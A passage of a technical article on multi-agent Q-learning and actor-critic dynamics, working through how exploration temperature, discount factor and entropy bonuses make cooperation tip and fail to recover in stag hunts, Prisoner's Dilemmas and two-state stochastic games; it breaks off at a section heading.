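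The slope of the curve is 1/(x(1 − x)). It is never less than 4, the value it takes at x = 1/2. A line with a slope of 4 or less can cross such a curve only once, so several symmetric rest points require a > 4, or

T < (CC − CD − DC + DD)/4

This gives a quick upper limit on any tipping temperature of this kind. For the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 (in the order CC, CD, DC, DD), the limit is 0.75. The actual threshold is lower, because a steep line can still cross the curve only once.

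### Why the policies cannot cycle

Counting rest points would be a poor forecast if the agents could circle around them forever. Exploration prevents this by shrinking every region of starting policies, and the equations for the log-odds u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) show how. With a suitable unit of time, they are

du/dt = Δ(y) − Tu and dv/dt = Δ(x) − Tv

where Δ is again the extra reward from cooperating. Take a small rectangle of starting points in the (u, v) plane. Two points with the same v have the same Δ(y), so the gap between their u values closes at rate T. The gap between v values closes at rate T in the same way, and the area of the rectangle shrinks at rate 2T. Now suppose that there were a closed orbit. Paths cannot cross it, so the region inside would keep the same area forever, which contradicts the shrinking.

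Kianercy and Galstyan stated the resulting convergence without a full proof. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives a full proof, which also rules out loops made of several rest points and the paths that join them.

In matching pennies without exploration (T = 0), the two players circle endlessly around the point where each plays both actions half the time. At any positive T they spiral into that point, though this can take very long when T is low. The proof covers only the equation, and only for two-action games. Q-learners that update one action at a time can still cycle.

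### The Prisoner's Dilemma has no tipping point

With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the sum CC − CD − DC + DD is 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1. Both a and b are then −1/T, and the rest-point equation is

−(1 + x)/T = ln(x/(1 − x))

The line slopes downward and the curve upward, so they cross exactly once at every temperature. At T = 1 the solution is x = 0.227, where both sides are about −1.23. At T = 0.3 it is x = 0.031, where both sides are about −3.44. Between these temperatures the rate of cooperation changes smoothly.

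More exploration produces more cooperation in this game. Lowering T from 1 to 0.3 reduces cooperation from 23 to 3 per cent, but no stable outcome disappears and there is no critical temperature. An experimenter might still mistake the drop for a collapse.

### The stag hunt tips at T ≈ 0.321

In the stag hunt, CC − CD − DC + DD = 4 − 0 − 3 + 2 = 3 and CD − DD = −2. So a = 3/T and b = −2/T, and multiplying the rest-point equation by T gives

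3x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x))

The line crosses zero at x = 2/3 whatever the temperature. Raising T turns it clockwise about that point. At a low temperature the line is steep and crosses the curve three times. As it flattens, the two upper crossings approach each other, and they merge when the line just touches the curve. At that moment the two slopes are equal:

a = 1/(x(1 − x)), so T = 3x(1 − x)

Substituting this T into the rest-point equation leaves one unknown:

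3x − 2 = 3x(1 − x) ln(x/(1 − x))

We can solve the equation by trying values of x. At x = 0.87, the left side is 0.610 and the right side is 0.645. At x = 0.88, they are 0.640 and 0.631, so the sides are equal somewhere between the two. At x = 0.878, both are 0.634, so the critical temperature is 3 × 0.878 × 0.122 = 0.321.

Hunters who have settled on cooperation still hunt the stag 88 per cent of the time just below this temperature, but the rate falls to about 0.2 per cent just above it, where the only remaining rest point is close to full defection. At that point x is so small that the equation is nearly −2 = T ln x, which gives x ≈ exp(−2/0.321) ≈ 0.002.

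The table gives the probability of cooperating at each rest point. The boundary column gives the stag hunt's unstable rest point.

| T | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt, defection | Stag hunt, boundary | Stag hunt, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.32 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
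| 0.33 | 0.041 | 0.002 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.20 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.463 | 0.49 | none | none |

Increasing exploration produces some warning before cooperation collapses, unlike increasing the bonus for defecting in the earlier stag-hunt example. Cooperation falls from 99 to 89 per cent as T goes from 0.2 to 0.32, and it falls faster near the threshold. The edge of the cooperative rest point's basin also rises, and at T = 0.32 it is only three percentage points below the rest point. Real learners fluctuate around a rest point, so they will probably tip at a temperature somewhat below 0.321.

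Only the ratio of payoffs to temperature matters, so multiplying every reward by 0.3 while leaving T at 0.1 has the same effect as raising T to 0.33, and the hunters again tip into defection. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) used the same equivalence in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* to treat a tax on a player's payoffs as a loss of rationality.

### The cusp

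Kianercy and Galstyan drew the boundary between one and three symmetric rest points for all payoffs at once, on a plane with a on one axis and b on the other. For any a above 4, the line can touch the curve at two places:

x = ½ [1 ± √(1 − 4/a)]

Each point of contact x gives a critical value b = ln(x/(1 − x)) − ax, and there are three rest points when b lies between the two critical values. For a = 9.34, the points of contact are x = 0.878 and x = 0.122, and the critical values of b are about −6.23 and −3.11. The stag hunt at its critical temperature has a = 3/0.321 ≈ 9.34 and b = −2/0.321 ≈ −6.23, so its b is at the lower critical value.

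The two edges are curves of saddle-node bifurcations, where a stable and an unstable rest point meet and vanish. As a falls to 4, the edges meet at a sharp point, the cusp, where b = −2. All three rest points merge there, at x = 1/2.

Changing T moves a game along a straight line toward or away from the origin of this plane, because a and b are both proportional to 1/T. The line passes through the cusp only if b = −a/2, which means that the two actions have equal payoffs against a partner who cooperates half the time. If two hare hunters earned 1 each instead of 2, then a = 2/T and b = −1/T, and the game would reach the cusp at T = 0.5. As T rose to 0.5, cooperation would fall continuously to 50 per cent in the cooperative convention and rise to 50 per cent in the defecting one, so the two would merge without a jump. A jump is the usual case, because avoiding one requires the payoffs to match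 exactly.

### Which convention survives

Exploration does not always favour defection. Game theorists call a convention in a symmetric game risk-dominant if its action has a higher expected payoff against a partner who picks at random. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, cooperating with such a partner earns 2 on average and defecting earns 2.5, so defection is risk-dominant.

Two hunters who both cooperate half the time will therefore move toward defection, while exploration makes two who never cooperate start to do so. So at every temperature there is a stable rest point with a cooperation rate between 0 and 1/2. This rest point is the defecting convention, and because it always exists, if either convention vanishes it must be cooperation.

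In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, a stag is worth 6 to each hunter, and the other payoffs are the same. Against a partner who chooses at random, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting still earns 2.5. By the same tangency calculation, the defecting convention disappears at T ≈ 0.73, after which learners that had been defecting move to about 98 per cent cooperation. A designer who wanted more cooperation should lower T in the earlier stag hunt but might do well to raise it in this one. Risk dominance also matters for learners with finite steps, which can switch back and forth between conventions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives the result that they spend more time cooperating when cooperation is risk-dominant.

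### Checking the game before sweeping a parameter

A change in temperature can end cooperation abruptly only if the learners have another stable outcome to move to, so the payoff table is the first thing to check. *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2023) supports this check with general results for large populations whose members revise their actions by the softmax rule. The rest points of this process are quantal response equilibria. When the noise is low enough, every strict Nash equilibrium has a stable rest point near it. When the noise is high enough, a single rest point attracts every starting state. A game with two or more strict Nash equilibria must therefore lose stable rest points at some noise level in between.

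In *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024) solved the rest-point equation explicitly for a single population with two actions. They proved that Prisoner's Dilemmas have one rest point at every noise level, while coordination games, such as the stag hunt, go from three to one as noise increases. Their formula gives a threshold of 1/T ≈ 3.11 for the stag hunt, which is again T ≈ 0.321.

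The agreement confirms the algebra, but a single population has only one rate of cooperation, so Gavin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover rest points where two agents cooperate at different rates. The stag hunt has no such points when both agents have the same temperature, because the agent that cooperated more would face the less cooperative partner and so have less reason to cooperate. That argument fails when a partner's cooperation makes defection more attractive, or when the agents explore at different rates. A game with several states also needs more than one payoff table. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) maps a two-state game in which the number of stable outcomes depends on both the discount factor and the strength of exploration.

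### When one agent explores more than the other

Suppose one stag hunter has a temperature close to zero, so it nearly always takes the better action. It hunts the stag as long as its partner cooperates more than 2/3 of the time. The partner then gains 1 by cooperating, so its odds of cooperating are exp(1/T) to 1, where T is its temperature. These odds stay above 2 to 1 until T reaches 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44. Cooperation can therefore survive when one agent's temperature is more than four times the critical temperature for two agents with equal temperatures. At T = 1.44 the first hunter switches to hares, and its partner's cooperation drops from 67 to 20 per cent.

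The same calculation for other temperatures gives the following limits.

| One hunter's T | Highest T of the other at which cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.321 | 0.321 |

The average temperature is therefore a poor predictor of whether a pair can keep cooperating. A pair at 0.1 and 0.7, which averages 0.4, can keep cooperating, while a pair at 0.33 each cannot. The value of 1.44 agrees with a closed formula that Yang and colleagues derived for the highest temperature at which the losing convention can exist.

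Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved a more general result for coordination games in which both agents prefer the same convention. The rest points for all pairs of temperatures form two separate surfaces. For the stag hunt here, both agents cooperate more than 2/3 of the time on the upper surface and less than half the time on the lower one. No pair of temperatures gives a rest point in the gap, so the agents can't move gradually from one convention to the other. Enough exploration by either agent alone removes the upper surface. Their experiments used a stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2 and 1.5 and followed a discretised version of the equation, so they don't test whether ordinary Q-learners tip at the same place.

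Unequal temperatures can also create stable outcomes in a game with a single Nash equilibrium. In an example from Kianercy and Galstyan, the first agent has a dominant action, which is better whatever the second agent does. The second agent prefers to match that action if the first takes it more than 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the dominant action is worth 1.1 more to the first agent than its alternative if the second matches it, but only 0.1 more if not. With no exploration, the first agent always takes the dominant action and the second matches it.

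Suppose the first agent now explores at T = 0.5 while the partner remains greedy. If the partner matches, the first agent takes the dominant action 90 per cent of the time, and the partner continues to match. If the partner does not match, the advantage of 0.1 is so small relative to T that the first agent takes the dominant action only 55 per cent of the time, and the partner has no reason to start matching. Both situations are stable, which counting Nash equilibria would not have revealed. They coexist when the first agent's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79, and outside that range only one remains.

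### Can a Prisoner's Dilemma gain extra rest points?

Kianercy and Galstyan's Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 2, has a single rest point at every pair of temperatures, as does the version with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. But their analysis allows three rest points in some games where both agents have a dominant action, provided that both explore. Some of these games are Prisoner's Dilemmas with a negative a if one agent's two actions swap names, although Kianercy and Galstyan do not point this out.

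For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 0.1 has two stable rest points when T = 0.2 for both agents. In one, the first agent cooperates 31 per cent of the time and the second 3 per cent, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the first case, the first agent's partner nearly always defects, so it would gain little more than 0.1 by defecting too. This is less than T, so it chooses fairly randomly. The second agent gains about 0.7 by defecting, because its partner cooperates 31 per cent of the time, so it defects almost always. The second agent earns about 1.6 per round and the first earns 0.2. A symmetric rest point, at which both cooperate 14 per cent of the time, is unstable. If one agent starts to cooperate slightly more, the other has a stronger reason to defect, and their cooperation rates move further apart.

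This example contradicts Kianercy and Galstyan's conclusion that a game with one Nash equilibrium always has one rest point when both agents have the same temperature. They reduce the tangency condition to a quadratic equation for T and assume that a positive solution requires roots of opposite signs, but in this game both roots are positive. Yang and colleagues' later classification allows up to three rest points when both agents have a dominant action.

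The exception is narrow, because a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs for both agents gains extra rest points at some temperatures only if DD − CD, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is less than about 9 per cent of DC − CC, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. In the example the ratio is 0.1 to 2, or 5 per cent, and the symmetric rest point is unstable for shared temperatures between about 0.03 and 0.27. With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 the ratio is 50 per cent, which is too high for extra rest points. Even where they exist, neither agent cooperates more than half the time at any of them, because defection always has the higher expected payoff. Exploration can split such a pair into an exploiter and a victim, but memoryless Q-learners in a one-state Prisoner's Dilemma have no cooperative convention that could collapse.

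## Changing exploration during training

Designers usually start training with a high exploration temperature, so that the agents try every action, and lower it as the agents' estimates improve. (For actor-critic learners, shrinking the entropy bonus has the same purpose.) If a game has two stable conventions at the final temperature, which one the agents reach also depends on the earlier temperatures.

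### Three schedules for the stag hunt

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, the cooperative convention disappears at T ≈ 0.321. The table gives the rate of cooperation when both hunters follow the same schedule and each temperature lasts until their policies settle. In the first two schedules the hunters start out cooperating.

| Schedule for T | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
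|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 1, then 0.3, then 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The first schedule stays below the critical temperature, so the hunters follow the cooperative rest point down to 94 per cent and back up. The second rises above it, so that rest point disappears and the hunters move to defection. The rest point reappears when T drops below 0.321 again, but by then the hunters are in the basin of defection. Both schedules end at T = 0.1, yet the hunters earn 4 per round after the first and 2 after the second. The third schedule, which resembles ordinary training, also ends in defection.

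Once both hunters estimate that defecting is better, no later change of temperature can reverse that. Under the softmax rule, each then cooperates less than half the time at any temperature. Against such a partner, cooperating earns at least 0.5 less than defecting, so the estimates keep favouring defection.

A short burst of exploration can be harmless, however. When T changes, the estimates stay where they are and only the policy jumps, so the quantity to follow is the gap g between an agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting. For two hunters that start alike it obeys

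dg/dt = α(3x − 2 − g), with x = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T))

Hunters who have settled on cooperation at T = 0.1 have a gap of about 1, and at that temperature they return to cooperation from any gap above 0.08. If T jumps to 0.5, the gap takes about 2.8/α updates to shrink to 0.08, or 280 updates when α = 0.01. If T jumps to 0.33 instead, it takes about 1,900 updates with the same α, because the rest point has only just disappeared and learning is still slow near where it was.

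Because the schedule runs on a fixed clock, learners with a larger α may tip during a burst that is too short to tip slower learners. The rate of cooperation is a poor guide to whether learners have tipped. Hunters with a gap of 0.1 cooperate only 55 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, but if T then drops to 0.1, they immediately cooperate 73 per cent of the time, which is enough for them to recover fully.

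### Convergence in potential games

These schedules rely on the policies settling whenever the temperature stops changing. The shrinking-area argument guarantees this for two agents with two actions each. Leonardos and Piliouras proved convergence for weighted potential games, which can have any number of agents and actions. Each such game has a single function of the joint action, called the potential. When one agent alone switches actions, its reward changes by the change in the potential times a positive constant specific to that agent.

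For the stag hunt, the potential is 1 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 0 otherwise. Leonardos and Piliouras took the average potential under the agents' policies and added each agent's entropy multiplied by its temperature. They showed that this sum rises along every path of the Q-learning equation until the policies stop changing. The agents therefore cannot cycle, even if their temperatures differ, and they approach a set of quantal response equilibria.

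For two hunters who both cooperate with probability x, the sum is x² + 2(1 − x)² plus 2T times the entropy of one hunter's policy. At T = 0.1, it has a peak near full cooperation and a higher one near full defection. The cooperative peak flattens as T rises and disappears at T = 0.321. The defection peak is higher, even though mutual defection has half the payoff of mutual cooperation, because the potential depends only on what an agent gains or loses by switching alone. A hunter who switches alone loses 2 from mutual defection but only 1 from mutual cooperation.

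They also proved that each agent's regret stays below a constant in any game. Regret is the agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, here with the entropy bonus included. This guarantee doesn't prevent defection, because a hunter who defects against a defector has almost no regret, even though both could earn twice as much by cooperating.

### Gains and losses without limit

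Theorem 4.1 of the same paper compares agents that always keep exploration low with agents that explore heavily for a while and then stop. For any number M, the agents that explore heavily end up with M times the rewards of the low-exploration agents in some games and 1/M of them in others.

The proof constructs both kinds of game. The harmful ones have payoffs 2M, 0, 2M − 1 and 2 (in the order CC, CD, DC, DD), and M = 2 gives the stag hunt above. Raising M makes cooperation more valuable but no more robust, because a hunter who defects while the other cooperates still loses only 1. The critical temperature stays at 0.321. With M = 1,000, a temporary rise to T = 0.5 would cut each hunter's reward from 2,000 per round to 2.

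In the beneficial games, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1.5 instead of 0. With this payoff, the tangency calculation gives a critical temperature of about 0.16 for the defecting convention. Agents that start in that convention and explore above this temperature move to cooperation and stay there after exploration ends. The proof assumes that the agents explore long enough to settle, so neither result applies to a very short burst of exploration.

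### Risk dominance

The two kinds of game differ in which convention is risk-dominant, meaning better against a partner who picks at random. The general definition, which also covers games where the agents have different payoffs, uses what each agent would lose by leaving a convention while the other stays. The risk-dominant convention is the one for which the product of the two agents' losses is larger. In the stag hunt, this is defection, with a product of 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 1 × 1 = 1 for cooperation.

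In symmetric games, heavy exploration favours the risk-dominant convention because an agent that explores heavily is close to a random partner. One such agent is enough to tip a pair into defection. Suppose two hunters are cooperating, and one's temperature rises from 0.1 to 1 while the other's stays at 0.1 throughout. The explorer first falls to cooperating 73 per cent of the time. This shrinks its partner's advantage from cooperating from 1 to 0.19, so the partner cooperates only 87 per cent of the time. The explorer's own advantage then shrinks, and its cooperation falls to 65 per cent. Because this is below 2/3, defecting now has the higher payoff for the partner. Eventually the explorer cooperates 12 per cent of the time and the partner almost never. When the explorer's temperature returns to 0.1, both defect.

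Theorem 4.2 shows when this outcome is certain. If each agent prefers the first action only when its partner takes it more than half the time, the rest points form two separate surfaces, as in the stag hunt. Once exploration has moved the agents to the surface with the risk-dominant convention, lowering the temperature cannot return them to the other surface.

The rest points form a single connected surface when the agents' interests conflict. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. Leonardos and Piliouras used a version in which the first convention gives agents 1 and 2 payoffs of 1.5 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 2, and a mismatch gives both zero. Agent 1 prefers the first action if agent 2 takes it more than 40 per cent of the time, while agent 2 prefers it only if agent 1 takes it more than 67 per cent of the time.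 Some equilibria lie between the two conventions and connect them, so exploration can end at either one. If both agents start by exploring heavily, the one that stops first gets its preferred convention, because the other then adapts to a partner who has already settled. The second convention is risk-dominant, but this does not determine which convention the agents reach.

### Schedules in simulation

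Leonardos and Piliouras tested two kinds of exploration schedule. In "explore-then-exploit", exploration starts high and falls steadily to zero. In the cyclical schedule, it starts low, peaks around the middle of the run and then falls to zero. In their stag hunt, every combination of the two schedules led the agents from every starting point to the risk-dominant convention rather than the better one. The agents also always reached the risk-dominant convention in a game where it paid both of them more, so exploration helped there. In the Battle of the Sexes, agent 1 followed the same schedule in two runs but ended in different conventions, depending on agent 2's schedule.

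Another experiment used a potential game with ten actions per agent and a highest potential of 10. When both agents explored cyclically, runs from all 100 starting points reached that maximum. When agent 2 explored less, all 100 runs ended at about 9.6, including those that started near the maximum. In both cases, exploration erased the effect of the starting point, and its intensity determined where the agents ended up.

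All these simulations followed the equation, not noisy Q-learning. Leonardos and Piliouras left out games without a potential because the results for those games depended on how they divided time into steps. Goll and colleagues modelled the algorithm more closely but kept the temperature constant to simplify the analysis.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) trained 900 agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. It lowered the temperature steadily during training, then measured cooperation with learning switched off and the temperature fixed. Agents that had explored more early in training cooperated less. This fits path dependence, but all the agents shared one neural network, so they were not independent learners. The paper attributes the collapse in cooperation to the network's failure to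 keep cooperative and defecting behaviour apart. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks reduced the collapse.

### Using a tipping point on purpose

If a temporary change can push agents out of a good convention, it can also push them out of a bad one. Yang and colleagues call this a hysteresis mechanism. Unlike a permanent subsidy, it requires the designer to intervene only for a limited time.

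Yang and colleagues describe an aircraft maker and a car maker choosing between two technologies. If both choose technology 1, the aircraft maker earns 10 and the car maker earns 2. If both choose technology 2, they earn 5 and 4 respectively. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. The firms start at technology 2, with temperatures of 1 for the aircraft maker and 2 for the car maker. A flat tax of 80 per cent on the aircraft maker cuts its payoffs to a fifth, which raises its effective temperature from 1 to 5. At that temperature, only one rest point remains. When the tax ends, the aircraft maker chooses technology 1 with probability 0.997.

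A tax of 80 per cent is far higher than necessary. With the car maker's temperature at 2, the old convention disappears once the aircraft maker's temperature passes about 1.51, which corresponds to a tax of 34 per cent. The change would be slow at a rate only just above that. If both firms fully adopt technology 1, their joint earnings rise from 9 to 12, but the car maker's earnings fall from 4 to 2.

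Wolpert and colleagues found sequences of small tax changes that raise both players' expected rewards at every step and still return the tax rates to their starting values. They compared three ways of choosing the steps. Players who each adjusted their own tax always did worse than players who bargained over each change or followed a regulator that maximised their total reward. Bargaining beat the regulator only when near-term rewards counted heavily. In some other sequences, one player loses at first and gains later, and Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player with a bond that both repay at the end.

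Yang and colleagues also describe a mechanism that keeps one agent exploring permanently. In some coordination games, the highest total reward comes from a mismatched pair of actions, which is not a Nash equilibrium. If one agent acts nearly at random, that mismatch occurs about half the time. In their example, this raises the total reward from about 1 at the best Nash equilibrium to about 1.5, out of a possible 2.

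The hysteresis mechanism cannot move agents from defection to cooperation in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2. Yang and colleagues' theorem excludes games in which both agents lose more by leaving the worse convention than by leaving the better one. A penalty on defection alone would work, since it changes the difference between the two actions' payoffs instead of scaling every payoff. At T = 0.1, a penalty of more than about 1.56 removes the defecting convention, and the agents keep cooperating after the penalty ends.

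### What the designer must know

Small errors in the estimated payoffs can reverse the effect. A temporary rise to T = 0.8 ends in cooperation if a stag is worth 6 to each hunter and in defection if it is worth 4. Cooperation is risk-dominant only when the stag is worth more than 5, so a designer has to know whether the true value is above or below that.

The effect of extra exploration also depends on the current convention. In the hunt where a stag is worth 4, it does no harm if the hunters already defect, but it ends cooperation if they cooperate. A designer who wants to keep a good convention also needs to stay some distance from the point where it collapses. Wolpert and colleagues warn that outside noise can push players past such a point, and that restoring the old parameters will not bring them back. They suggest that staying clear of it may be worth a lower total reward.

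The other agents' exploration can decide whether the intervention works. The temporary tax on the aircraft maker leads to technology 1 when the car maker's temperature is 2, but when it is 1, the firms return to technology 2 after the tax ends. The outcome changes at 1.44, which Yang and colleagues call the inverting temperature. Below it, the car maker holds to its preference so firmly that the aircraft maker follows the car maker as the aircraft maker's own exploration falls.

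A designer can sometimes work out an unknown temperature from behaviour. At a rest point, an agent's log-odds of choosing an action equal that action's payoff advantage divided by T. At the start of the example, the aircraft maker chooses technology 1 with probability 0.05, which makes technology 1 worth 3.7 less to the car maker than the alternative. The car maker chooses technology 1 with probability 0.14, so its log-odds are −1.8 and its temperature is about 2. This works only if the agent is a softmax learner that has settled and still makes visible mistakes. A stag hunter who has settled on defection at T = 0.1 cooperates about twice in a billion rounds, which is too rare to estimate its temperature.

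## The discount factor at which cooperation collapses

In a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory or a changing environment, defecting earns more at every discount factor γ. Cooperation can become stable if defecting now lowers an agent's future rewards and the agents give those rewards enough weight. A fall in γ reduces that weight, so it can tip them into defection.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with two states

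Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, studied games in which the players' actions change the environment. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng and colleagues apply their actor-critic equation to a simple game of this kind, with a good state and a bad state. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b1 in the good state or b2 in the bad one, where b1 > b2 > c. The next round takes place in the good state if both agents cooperate and in the bad state if either defects.

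Cooperating always costs c in the current round. It affects the next state only if the partner cooperates too, because a single defection is enough to bring about the bad state. Let x be the probability that the partner cooperates in the current state, and let W be how much more the good state is worth than the bad one. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting then gains

γxW − c

W depends on how the agents behave in each state, so each convention has its own condition for stability.

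If the partner always defects, x is 0 and cooperating loses c. Mutual defection is therefore stable at every discount factor.

Suppose instead that both agents cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one (conditional cooperation). The good state then lasts forever and is worth (b1 − c)/(1 − γ), and the bad state lasts forever and is worth nothing. In the good state, cooperating gains γ(b1 − c)/(1 − γ) − c, which is positive when

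γ > c/b1

In the bad state the partner defects, so defecting is better there, as the convention requires.

If both agents cooperate in both states (full cooperation), a defection costs them only one round in the bad state before they return to the good one. W is therefore just b1 − b2. Cooperating gains γ(b1 − b2) − c in either state, and the condition is

γ > c/(b1 − b2)

Full cooperation needs a higher γ because its penalty for defecting is milder. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives the same two conditions for ε-greedy Q-learning. It also proves the general rule behind them, which is that a convention is stable under both kinds of learning if every action it prescribes earns strictly more than the alternatives.

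### What happens as the discount factor falls

With b1 = 3, b2 = 1.5 and c = 1, conditional cooperation is stable above γ = 0.333 and full cooperation above γ = 0.667. Agents that never make mistakes stay in the good state under either convention, so an observer would see 100 per cent cooperation and could not tell which threshold applied.

A pair of conditional cooperators is unaffected when γ falls below 0.667. A pair of full cooperators may keep cooperating in the good state, becoming conditional cooperators, or may stop cooperating altogether. For them, cooperating becomes unprofitable in both states at once at 0.667. Suppose γ drops to 0.5 and both agents cooperate with probability 0.99 in either state. Under the equation without an entropy bonus, the two probabilities fall together to zero. If the agents instead start at 0.99 in the good state and 0.9 in the bad one, cooperation in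 the bad state collapses first. This makes the bad state worse, so cooperation in the good state becomes profitable again and recovers.

No cooperation can therefore last below the lower threshold, but some pairs tip into defection at the upper one. Any pair of identical learners that cooperates no more often in the good state than in the bad one ends in complete defection when γ is below 0.667.

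The two conventions also respond very differently to mistakes. Suppose each agent takes the wrong action in 1 per cent of rounds. Under conditional cooperation, the pair leaves the good state after about 50 rounds and returns only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. The pair therefore spends only about 0.5 per cent of its time in the good state, even though conditional cooperation can be stable in the equations. Full cooperators return almost at once and spend 98 per cent of their time there.

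### Why raising it again does not restore cooperation

Once both agents defect, x is close to zero, so γxW is too, however large γ is. Cooperating still reduces an agent's payoff by c. A more patient agent gives more weight to the good state but cannot bring it about alone.

The same formula gives the level of cooperation a pair needs to recover. If the agents always defect in the bad state, they move toward cooperation in the good state only if they already cooperate there with probability above √(c/(γb1)). If they cooperate equally often in both states, that probability must exceed √(c/(γ(b1 − b2))). Each expression is the square root of the ratio of the convention's threshold to γ.

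| γ | Cooperation needed in the good state, if both always defect in the bad one | Cooperation needed, if equal in both states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Conditional cooperators who tip into defection at γ = 0.3 will therefore keep defecting when γ returns to 0.9. Learning would bring them back to cooperation only if they already cooperated in more than 61 per cent of rounds in the good state.

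A short drop in γ may not disrupt cooperation, though. Without an entropy bonus, an actor-critic learner's preference for cooperating keeps growing as long as cooperating returns more than defecting. For conditional cooperators, the gain from cooperating is 17 at γ = 0.9, while the loss at γ = 0.3 is only 0.143. They would therefore need to spend about 119 times as long at 0.3 as they had at 0.9 to undo the preference they had built up. A simulation that lowered γ and ended too soon would put the tipping point well below 0.333.

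An entropy bonus limits this build-up. If z is the log-odds of cooperating, Geng and colleagues' equation becomes

dz/dt = γxW − c − ηz

in suitable units of time. The last term makes the influence of past gains fade exponentially at rate η, so the learners respond to a change in γ within a few multiples of 1/η.

### When collapse is only a risk

A single defection often damages a shared resource only with some probability. In a 2020 paper on collective action under risk of collapse, Barfuss and co-authors concluded that caring for the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a "comedy". The two-state game gives a simple threshold for this case. If a defection in the good state brings on the bad state with probability q, conditional cooperation is stable when

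γ > c/(c + q(b1 − c))

With b1 = 3 and c = 1, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.333 when collapse is certain (q = 1) to 0.5 when q = 0.5 and 0.833 when q = 0.1. Treating a one-in-ten risk of collapse as certain would therefore make a forecast far too optimistic about cooperation.

Full cooperation is possible only with much less uncertainty. If the agents can still restore the good state in one round of mutual cooperation, the condition is γ > c/(q(b1 − b2)). With b2 = 1.5, no discount factor satisfies this when q is below two-thirds. Because the bad state is so easy to leave, a small risk of entering it does not deter defection.

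Larger groups face a similar problem. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* considers a game in which k agents can each contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r1 in the good state and r2 in the bad one, and the agents share the result equally. The chance of collapse equals the fraction of agents that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Full cooperation requires, among other conditions, that k < r1 + γ(r1 − r2). With r1 = 2.8 and r2 = 1.2, four agents can sustain it if γ is above 0.75, but five cannot at any discount factor. A single defector in a larger group has less effect on the environment and loses a smaller return on the contribution it withholds.

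### An entropy bonus as a way back

Once a pair of agents has settled on defection, raising γ cannot make them cooperate, but more exploration sometimes can. Geng and colleagues report that a moderate entropy bonus removes the defecting outcome and leaves a cooperative one that the agents reach from any starting policy, provided that γ is high enough. Agents that explore sometimes both cooperate by chance. This takes them to the good state often enough that cooperating yields a higher return than defecting, so they learn to cooperate. They still defect occasionally because they continue to explore, and if the bonus is too large, they act almost at random.

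Whether such a moderate bonus exists depends on the payoffs. If both agents choose at random in both states, x is 1/2 and W is (b1 − b2)/2, so cooperating is the better action only if

γ(b1 − b2) > 4c

When this holds, identical learners with a large enough bonus have a single rest point, at which they cooperate more than half the time. Otherwise, at every η, there is a stable rest point at which they cooperate less than half the time. The condition plays the same role as risk dominance in the stag hunt.

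The game with b1 = 3 and b2 = 1.5 fails this test, since γ(b1 − b2) is at most 1.5. At γ = 0.9, a pair that starts in defection cooperates 10 per cent of the time when η is 0.45 and 30 per cent when it is 1.04. The pair never cooperates more than half the time, and it returns to defection when the bonus ends. A bonus can even do harm in this game, because once η exceeds about 0.078, agents that cooperate equally often in both states can no longer sustain a high rate of cooperation.

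A game with b1 = 10, b2 = 2 and c = 1 passes the test at γ = 0.9. The table shows where a pair that has settled on defection ends up for several bonus sizes.

| η | Rate of cooperation in each state |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | above 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

The jump occurs at η ≈ 0.515, where the defecting rest point disappears. A designer could raise the bonus to 0.6, wait for the pair to reach cooperation, and then remove the bonus. The agents would keep cooperating because γ is well above the full-cooperation threshold of 0.125. A bonus of 0.5 would achieve very little.

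### What the simulations test

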